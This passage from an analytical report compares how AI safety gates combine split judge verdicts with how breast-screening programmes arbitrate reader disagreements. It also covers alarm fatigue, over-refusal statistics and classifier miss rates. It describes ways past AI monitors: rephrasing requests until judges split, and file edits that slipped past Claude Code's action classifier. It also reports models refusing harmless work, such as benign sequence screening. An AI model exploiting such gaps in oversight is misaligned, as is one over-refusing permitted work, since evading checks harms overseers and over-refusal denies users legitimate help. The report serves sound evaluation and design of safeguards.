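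In most European programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and each decides whether the clinic should call her back for more tests. When they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. At some centres, the third reader or group also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged, to reduce the number of women called back.

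*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have called back 4.76% of them. An any-flag rule would have called back the 6.19% flagged by at least one of the two readers. Arbitration cut this to 4.08%, sparing about 17,000 women further tests. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted. Two readers with arbitration therefore found more cancers and called back fewer women than a single reader would have.

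The 627 extra cancers were smaller than the others on average, less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes and more often confined to the milk ducts. A correct flag from only one reader may therefore be worth less than a unanimous one, because readers tend to agree on the cancers that are largest and easiest to see.

These figures count only the cancers the programme found, so the 7,055 would not include a cancer that a reader flagged and the arbiter dismissed. Public Health England's *NHS Breast Screening Programme Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that an arbiter can reduce false alarms but can't increase sensitivity, since an arbiter sees only what a reader has already flagged. To learn how much sensitivity arbitration loses, researchers have to follow the women whom the arbiters decided not to recall.

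*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists scored each examination from 1 to 5. If either gave a score of 2 or more, the examination went to a consensus discussion, and a third radiologist joined if the two could not agree. Only one radiologist flagged the examination for 35,818 women, and screening found cancer in 697 of them, or about 2%. When both flagged it, screening found cancer in about 16%. A lone flag was usually wrong, but lone flags accounted for 23% of the cancers that screening found.

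The group dismissed 30,242 women after discussing their examinations. Doctors later diagnosed 117 of them with an interval cancer, one found between screenings, usually because of symptoms. The next screening, two years later, found cancer in another 277. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time, so they can't all count as arbitration errors. But the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for those whom both radiologists had passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that dismissed women might benefit from personalised follow-up.

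### How arbiters overruled correct flags

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what arbiters discard. The study used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres to compare two ways of reading mammograms. The human arm used both readers' original decisions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's decisions with those of a Google model. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms, following each centre's usual rules.

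Warren and colleagues had the women's records for 39 months after the screening, so they could count cancers that nobody had found at the time. The table shows results before arbitration, when a flag from either reader counted, and after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
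| Found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The long follow-up includes many cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the first screening, which helps explain the low sensitivity of around 50%. The 100% in the human arm is true by definition, because those are the cancers the original readers had flagged.

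Arbitration reduced false alarms in both arms. In the AI arm, it cut the share of healthy women called back from 11.8% to 3.2%. But it also removed nearly all of the AI arm's advantage in finding cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards it was ahead by about 9, a difference that chance could explain.

The arbiters sided with the human readers and overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Most of the 93 were therefore cancers that two human readers and the original arbiters had also failed to act on.

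Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to doubt the evidence in front of them, and calling the woman back might not have revealed the cancer. In another 24, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The arbiters could compare the new images with the old ones, which the AI could not, and may have dismissed its flag when they saw no change. The display may have made matters worse because it showed boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so arbiters couldn't tell a strong flag from a weak one. Many of the discarded cases also had boxes in irrelevant places. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 arbiters said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest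 of five answers.

Whether the arbiters were too strict with the AI depends on how much worse it is to delay a cancer diagnosis than to call a woman back unnecessarily. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags on women without cancer, or about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. Someone who thinks a delayed diagnosis is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary callback would have preferred that they never overrule the AI. If we count only the 48 cancers that the AI had located at least in part, the break-even ratio rises to about 48.

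### A third reader and a second look

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15,356 women in Germany in which an AI model joined the two human readers. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus conference of the two readers and a programme director. The two readers alone would have found 105 cancers and called back 689 women. With the AI, the programme found 115 cancers and called back 838 women, or about 14 more false alarms for each extra cancer. Most of the added work fell on the conference, whose caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264, about 86 more cases for each extra cancer.

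The conference evidently accepted some flags that only the AI had raised, but this doesn't show that German arbiters treated the AI more fairly than British ones did. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the conference recommended no further tests, so their results would miss any cancer the conference wrongly dismissed.

The kinds of cancer also matter. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the readers found, including four of an aggressive type, triple-negative. A programme would have missed those 13 if it let the AI overrule the readers, and the ten that only the AI found if it let the readers overrule the AI without discussion.

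Another German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), describes a "safety net" in the viewing software that asked radiologists to reconsider cases they had passed, before any arbitration. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If they passed an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses.

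In the opposite kind of split, where the AI had classed an examination as normal but a radiologist flagged it, the programme held 8,032 consensus conferences and called back 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 1% of callbacks, compared with about 38% of those that began with an accepted alert. An arbiter who knows which judge flagged the case, and how confident the other was, can do much better than one who knows only that the two disagree and would treat both kinds of split alike. Still, letting the AI's "normal" verdict decide would have missed those 20 cancers.

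Radiologists detected more cancers when they used the AI viewer (6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7 without it, after adjustment) and called women back at about the same rate. They chose when to use it, so some of the difference might reflect that choice, although Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between reader pairs and between cases.

### Where the comparison with AI judges breaks down

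The mammography results suggest that an arbiter can discard many correct flags while improving the overall figures. The same could happen at an AI gate, but the numbers won't transfer.

After a callback, further scans and perhaps a biopsy usually establish whether the woman has cancer, and a cancer that everyone misses tends to show up within a few years. No comparable check exists for a misleading answer about benefits. The error may never be discovered, and even experts may disagree about whether it was an error, as Afrasyab's two clinicians often did. An operator can therefore measure an arbiter's errors only against labels that are open to dispute.

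The breast screening arbiters also had earlier mammograms, which the AI lacked. A reviewer who reads only the chatbot's answer and the judges' verdicts has no such advantage and may repeat the judges' mistakes. Giving reviewers the whole conversation and the official guidance would help, particularly if the judges saw only part of this material.

Unlike tumours in a screening programme, people adapt to get past a safety gate. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can rephrase a request until the judges split, then keep trying until a reviewer releases one. If each such attempt independently has a 10% chance of release, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Reviewers therefore need to see whether the same user's earlier requests went to arbitration, a check that breast screening doesn't need.

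Chatbot reviewers also have less time to decide. A woman can wait a few days for the result of a consensus conference, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds and may leave before a reviewer opens the case.

### Escalation and debate among AI judges

Makers of AI safety benchmarks already send close votes to people. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses five AI judges to vote on whether a model understood a request, whether its response was harmful and whether it refused. People review three-to-two splits, but four-to-one votes stand. As a result, no person looks at a response that only one judge considered harmful, the kind of case where the NHS arbiters most needed to be careful.

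Pan and colleagues used a simpler version to check the benchmark's own images and videos, requiring two models to agree that each one matched its description. After two rounds of checking and regenerating, 96 of 1,944 were still unresolved, and three people settled all of them. Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, similarly propose that in safety-critical work, such as sorting hospital referral letters, a person should review critical verdicts when the evaluators' agreement is low. They would also judge the severity of an error by its context, so an operator could refer a four-to-one split about medication to a person, but not one about tone.

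A gate with a single judge has no splits, but it can escalate cases when that judge has low confidence. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. If its highest probability was at least 0.9, its verdict stood. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the item without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's decision was final. On 1,610 pairs of responses testing qualities including correctness, helpfulness and safety, the system escalated 31% of cases. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

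The share of cases that needed escalating varied widely with the material. In a later test on two new sets of harder questions, the system had to escalate 74% of cases to match GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold using about 100 labelled examples of the operator's own material, and allowing for chance in such a small sample. Doing so reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

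Escalation can't correct an error that the first judge makes with confidence, or one that both judges share. Li and colleagues report 2,332 items on which JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1. JEV was wrong on about 50 of them, and GPT-6 was right and wrong on the same items with only 2 exceptions. Some of those errors were probably faulty labels, but an operator could not have found the real ones by escalating. JEV was also confidently wrong more often when the worse of two responses was more elaborately written. A polished answer that leaves out an important condition could get past a safety judge in the same way.

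Judges can also debate a case before one of them decides. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of a small model different roles. All three worked from the same five safety considerations, chosen to suit the case. A critic looked for violations in a response, a defender offered innocent interpretations, and after a few rounds a judge read the exchange and scored the risk. The researchers used Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) to measure how well the results agreed with human labels on 11,100 responses to attempts to make chatbots misbehave.

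With Qwen3-14B, debate reached a kappa of 0.73. An earlier multi-agent method reached 0.55 with the same model, and the much larger GPT-4o, judging alone, reached 0.76 at about twice the price. Most of the benefit came from the first few rounds. So debate can make a small judge nearly as good as a large one, although these figures don't show whether debate beats a vote among different models.

Judges who confer may agree for the wrong reasons. The debate can stop once the critic and defender agree on the level of risk, but two copies of one model may share a blind spot and quickly agree on the wrong level. Li and colleagues note in general terms that a second judge that sees the first one's verdict has more information, but its errors then depend on the first judge's. A judge that is alone in correctly flagging a violation could drop the flag during the discussion, leaving a unanimous pass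 that looks more trustworthy than the original split.

Lin, Shen and colleagues warn that without reliable human labels, a judge that appears to improve may only be conforming to another judge. To prevent this in their own labelling, they had two more people score a response whenever the scores from a person and two AI models differed by more than two points on a ten-point scale. The two people did not see the models' scores. The AI scores helped to decide which responses needed another look but had no part in the final label.

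### A procedure for split verdicts

The evidence supports a procedure like this for a gate on single outputs. The details are suggestions, since no one has tested the full procedure.

1. **Decide who may overrule a flag.** Public Health England recommends that arbiters have more than two years' experience, read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and take part in the clinics where women have further tests, so that they learn how their decisions turn out. The director of screening approves each arbiter and documents the decision. A gate's operator could likewise keep a list of approved reviewers for each subject, such as benefits or self-harm. Someone whose targets depend on releasing answers quickly should not be on it, and an AI judge should be able to overrule a flag only in categories where the operator has measured how often it does so wrongly.

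2. **Collect the verdicts separately.** Each judge gives a verdict, a probability and the rule it thinks the answer breaks, before it sees any other judge's view. If the judges confer later, the gate keeps the original verdicts as well as the final ones.

3. **Fill in missing verdicts.** If verdicts go missing at random as often as in the tests by Jain and colleagues, about 2,640 of 10,000 answers will lack at least one of the three, more than the number of splits. Referring them all to people would swamp the reviewers, so the gate should first try again and then use a substitute judge. If there is still a gap, it should refer the answer and never count the gap as a pass. Li and colleagues' system escalates every invalid output for the same reason. In the NHS study, the AI could not read 8.7% of cases, including those of women with breast implants. Warren and colleagues note that these would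 still need two human readers, and reduced their estimate of the time saved accordingly.

4. **Sort the answers by what the flags say.** The gate sends answers with no flags and blocks those that every judge flags. For splits, it uses the operator's cost ratio to decide which to block, refer or pass. A single flag for a grave and irreversible harm, such as help with making a poison, can be enough to block the answer until a reviewer has read it, even if the gate passes lone flags about politeness.

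5. **Have the reviewer read the answer before the verdicts.** The NHS arbiters looked at the mammograms first and only then at the earlier readers' notes and the AI's markings. A reviewer who forms a view first is less likely to side with the majority out of habit. The reviewer should then see each judge's reason and probability, but need not know which verdicts came from a person and which from an AI model.

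6. **Require a reason that answers the flag.** To release the winter fuel answer, the reviewer would have to explain why its first line won't mislead a pensioner with other income. "Two judges passed it" or "this judge is oversensitive" would not be enough. If the reviewer can't answer the objection, they can correct the answer or block it. For the gravest categories, a second reviewer should have to agree before a flagged answer goes out.

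7. **Fix the outcome for when time runs out.** If the gate releases answers that nobody has reviewed in time, it becomes most lenient when it is busiest. For a chatbot, a sensible default is to withhold the answer and send a link to the official guidance. An agent that wants to delete records can wait. But if it wants to send an ambulance, waiting may be the more dangerous error, so the operator may prefer to let it act and alert a person at once. Someone has to make these choices for each type of action in advance, because no one will have time to make them during an emergency.

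8. **Keep the dissent on record.** For every split, the gate stores the original verdicts, the name of whoever overruled a flag, their reason and how long they took. A score that shows only the final verdict would hide the 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed. The Norwegian figures suggest that dismissed flags deserve more follow-up than unanimous passes, so a different reviewer should recheck a random sample of them without knowing the first decision. Public Health England asks services to review each arbiter's results every year. A chatbot that handles thousands of questions a week could do so every month, and look in particular for any judge whose flags reviewers usually dismiss but later turn out to be right.

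## How many false alarms can a gate carry?

A reviewer who opens a flagged answer needs to know the gate's precision, or how likely the answer is to contain a violation. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, flagged violations make up a share br of all items and flagged safe items a share (1 − b)f, so

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

In the running example, the any-flag rule has a recall of 0.992 and a false-alarm rate of 0.143, while majority rule has a recall of 0.896 and a false-alarm rate of 0.007. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers at three base rates.

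| Base rate | Violations caught, any-flag | False alarms, any-flag | Precision, any-flag | Precision, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 992 | 1,284 | 44% | 93% |
| 1% | 99 | 1,412 | 6.6% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,425 | 0.7% | 11% |

Under the any-flag rule, a reviewer reads about 15 flagged answers for each violation when the base rate is 1%, and about 145 when it is 0.1%, even though the judges are equally accurate in both cases. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the base rate, which is a hard target when violations are rare.

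Some alarms in use are no more precise than that. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 collision warnings that controllers in West African airspace received over 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false, a precision of 0.6%.

### How false alarms turn into misses

If reviewers act on only a share h of the real violations that the gate flags, and release the rest, then

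effective recall = r × h.

The any-flag rule catches 99.2 violations in the running example, and majority rule catches 89.6. If reviewers act on every majority flag, the any-flag rule loses its advantage once they overlook more than one in ten of the violations it flags.

Limited time alone can have this effect. Suppose the reviewers can read 500 of every 10,000 answers. Under majority rule, they read all 161 flagged answers. The any-flag rule flags 1,511, so if they choose 500 at random, they read about a third and find about 33 violations. If the gate releases the unread answers, it misses about 67 violations, compared with 10 under majority rule. Withholding them would stop those violations but leave about 945 people with harmless questions waiting for a reply. If the reviewers read the answers with two or three flags first, they find about 92 violations.

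Reviewers may also stop paying attention, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false and intensive-care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% after it. The rest of the time they silenced the alarm, ignored it, responded late or switched it off without looking for the cause. If gate reviewers acted on 38.9% of real violations, the any-flag rule's effective recall would fall to 39%. But many of the alarms nurses dismissed were probably false, so the figure doesn't show how many emergencies they missed.

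Surveys suggest the problem is widespread. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that 93% of nurses in one study said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Evidence on the wider effects is less consistent. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, links fatigue to mistrust and delayed responses, but one study it covers found no significant association with burnout.

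Aviation researchers have tested the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to a system that is often wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicting traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring a poor alarm can therefore be a sensible use of attention, even though it makes a real alert easier to miss.

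Air traffic controllers did not show the effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records around 497 conflict alerts, of which 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that an even higher share of en-route conflict alerts, 62%, were nuisance alerts that needed no action. The controllers probably did well because they were already watching the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that they often responded before the alert sounded. A gate's reviewer usually has no such independent view, because they see an answer only if the gate flags it.

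The closest test for AI comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

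Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the classifier, and its announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate to compare with the 89%.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

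*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. They therefore miss more targets but also make fewer false alarms. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the trials contained one and 40% when a tenth did, while their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%.

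This matters for the choice of voting rule, because the rule determines how common violations are in the reviewers' queue. In the running example, 56% of flagged answers contain a violation under majority rule, close to the 50% in the experiments, but only 6.6% do under the any-flag rule. If reviewers overlook 7% of the violations in the majority-rule queue, the any-flag rule catches fewer violations overall when they overlook more than 16% in its longer queue. A miss rate that high is plausible given the experimental results.

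However, these experiments did not involve reviewing chatbot answers, and the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they were right. When people got no feedback, studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells found little or no effect. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. Gate reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they might drift towards flagging too much instead.

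The estimated average effect may also be too high. Larger, more precise studies found smaller shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. But they found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience may not protect reviewers from these shifts.

An operator could add known violations to the queue to make violations less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planting known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen the images. Planting may not help much if reviewers' minds wander, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) identify as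 the main reason people missed rare targets in their 60-person experiment.

### What over-blocking costs users

When no reviewer steps in, a false alarm leaves the user with a harmless request refused, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones that contain similar words.

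Measured false-alarm rates vary widely with the test prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in the older XSTest benchmark, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer, harder FalseReject. Test prompts also affect results for separate safety filters. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one filter blocked harmful prompts at a rate 87 percentage points above its rate for ordinary harmless prompts, but only 22 points above its rate for harmless prompts chosen to be difficult.

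On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would not reduce the classifier's blocks, which make up almost three quarters of the total.

Some professionals face more refusals because their work involves crime or other sensitive subjects. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a legal office could run on its own computers and found that telling the models about the user's legal authority could increase refusals. It notes a similar result in cybersecurity, where models refused more when users said they had authorisation.

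Over-refusal has been studied less in languages other than English. The original OR-Bench tool for detecting refusals works only in English, so the legal study added French and German word lists drawn from models' own replies. An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose one user in 20 writes in a dialect, and the gate wrongly flags 20% of safe answers in that dialect and 5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 5.75%, close to what most users experience, even though users of the dialect lose safe answers four times as often. An operator needs to measure the rate for each group separately.

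Over-refusal can also interfere with safety work. When *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards, some models refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, compared with 76.4% and 6.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. If a laboratory treated each refusal as a flag, switching from Opus to Sonnet would raise recall by about 6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 31, though the difference in recall could be chance. If 1% of sequences were toxins, the switch would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 480 times as bad as a false alarm.

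Users may even pay for a false alarm. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model replies. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### What AI laboratories chose

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched its model Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier initially blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better classifier would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Sending blocked questions to another model made each false alarm less disruptive than a plain refusal.

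In a small test, an independent tester, seconds0, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all those on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier catches as many violations as the old one, its precision is more than six times as high. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no recall figure. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepted that some harmless uses would remain blocked.

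OpenAI made a similar choice for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This also affects harmless users, so they can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In biology, the model itself became more lenient. On OpenAI's tests, it refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the most serious ones, up from 4.2%. In an early test, the separate safeguards around the model had a recall of 93.5% on prompts from testers attempting tasks related to new biological threats. Recall alone doesn't show how many harmless prompts were also blocked, since a gate that blocked everything would score 100%.

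OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the false-alarm and miss rates for the classifier that checks the programming agent's actions. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks only the actions the first has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

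| | Safe actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms per 10,000 actions and adds about one miss. At that rate, the second stage is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. But the test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

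A single false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. On average, it would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 safe actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Long tasks would be impractical at the first stage's rate, and users might switch the checks off.

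Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The rate can be much higher on difficult cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases in which 81% of the risky actions got through. Many of the missed actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier.

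### How referral can hide the cost

A gate's count of wrongful blocks can be low because it sends doubtful items to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show how much this can distort the results. They audited their own system, CASCADE, which checks text for hidden instructions that could hijack an AI agent when it uses outside tools. CASCADE allows each item, denies it or refers it to a person. Of the 5,000 test items, 3,479 were malicious.

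Without its optional AI reviewer, CASCADE flagged 94.77% of the malicious items, but it denied only 51 items and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of all traffic. If referrals count as flags, its false-alarm rate was 11.70%. Counting only denials lowers that rate to 1.51% but also cuts recall to 0.80%. Quoting the 94.77% with the 1.51% would be misleading, because only the first figure counts referrals as flags.

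Adding the AI reviewer changed what happened to 1,492 items without changing the headline scores:

| | Without AI reviewer | With AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a person | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Denied | 51 | 1,543 |
| Safe items denied | 23 | 72 |
| Recall, counting referrals as flags | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| False-alarm rate, counting referrals as flags | 11.70% | 11.70% |

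The second version needs far less human work but wrongly denies three times as many safe items. All 23 wrongful denials in the first version came from a component meant to check outputs, but CASCADE ran it on the start of each input. The component reacted to words such as "password" and blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

The referral share is high partly because 70% of the test items were malicious. If only 1% were, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, CASCADE would refer about 1,100 of every 10,000 items, of which only 94 would be malicious. The real workload could be heavier, because about two thirds of the test items were texts inside standard templates, which made them easier to classify. On distinct texts without templates, the false-alarm rate was 21.13% and recall was 85.84%.

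The base rate also affects whether the AI reviewer should be able to release items. It judged 90 of the referred items harmless, but CASCADE's rules kept them all in the queue. Releasing them would have removed 57 false alarms and added 33 misses. On the test set, this is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the limit rises to about 390 times, so most operators should probably let the reviewer release items it judges harmless.

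### Why F1 is a poor guide for a gate

Papers on safety filters often summarise both errors in one score, F1, which combines precision and recall. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of catches, false alarms and misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A miss and a false alarm add the same amount to F1's denominator, though they are rarely equally harmful. F1 is also the same whether a case is denied or referred, so both versions of CASCADE score 94.82%. In the running example, majority rule scores 0.69 and the any-flag rule scores 0.12. Someone who relied on F1 would choose majority rule, even if they agreed with the charity that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

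F-beta lets the operator give misses more weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Each miss now counts β² times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. The common F2 score therefore uses a weight of 4, and the charity would need a β of about 14. With that β, the any-flag rule scores 0.93 and majority rule 0.89. With the government department's ratio of 20, the any-flag rule scores 0.59 and majority rule 0.87. Both results agree with the earlier cost calculation, but F-beta can disagree with it because catches also appear in the denominator. F-beta starts to favour the any-flag rule at a ratio of about 124, although the break-even ratio is 140. An operator who knows the cost ratio should compare the expected costs directly.

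An operator without an agreed ratio can use the Neyman–Pearson test, which sets a maximum false-alarm rate and compares gates by their recall within it. For example, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report that MINDGUARD, another defence against hidden instructions, catches 91.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, while its most permissive setting raises false alarms to 38.9%. The maximum can be based on how many items people have time to review. If reviewers can read 500 of every 10,000 answers, and about 90 of those 500 contain real violations, the other 410 can be false alarms, which is about 4% of the 9,900 safe answers. Majority rule, at 0.7%, is well within that limit, but the any-flag rule, at 14%, would need three times as many reviewers.

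## Does the precautionary principle favour the strictest verdict?

So far, the case for the any-flag rule has depended on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Some people would defend the rule without estimating that ratio, by appealing to the precautionary principle. Governments and environmental groups developed the principle for hazards that scientists suspect but haven't confirmed, and some aid organisations now cite it in their AI policies. The main texts on the principle support much less than the popular version, "better safe than sorry", which suggests that an operator should always follow the strictest judge.

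### Three separate claims

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This is a modest requirement, since a government can still decline to act if the measure would cost too much.

The Wingspread statement, which 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

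These claims have different consequences for a gate. If uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, an operator can't ignore a flag just because the judge hasn't proved a violation. If uncertainty justifies action, the operator should respond to the flag, but could do so by sending the answer to a reviewer instead of blocking it. The claim about the burden of proof comes closest to the any-flag rule, because a gate that requires every judge to approve an answer will block it after one flag. But that claim is about who must provide the evidence, not how much is enough, so an operator could require proof of safety and still accept approval from two of three judges.

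The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the most detailed guidance. The Commission reserves the principle for cases where scientists have identified a possible harm but can't assess the risk with enough certainty. Any measures should be proportionate and consistent with those for similar risks. Officials should compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and review the measures as evidence improves. The Commission warns against aiming for zero risk and accepts that doing nothing can be the right response.

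European law puts the burden of proof on makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, who need approval before they can sell them. The European Commission declines to extend this to all products. A release gate for a new AI model could work like drug approval, with the developer supplying evidence of safety. The same approach would be impractical for an output gate, since nobody can prepare a safety case for each of thousands of answers.

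### From one flag to a blocked answer

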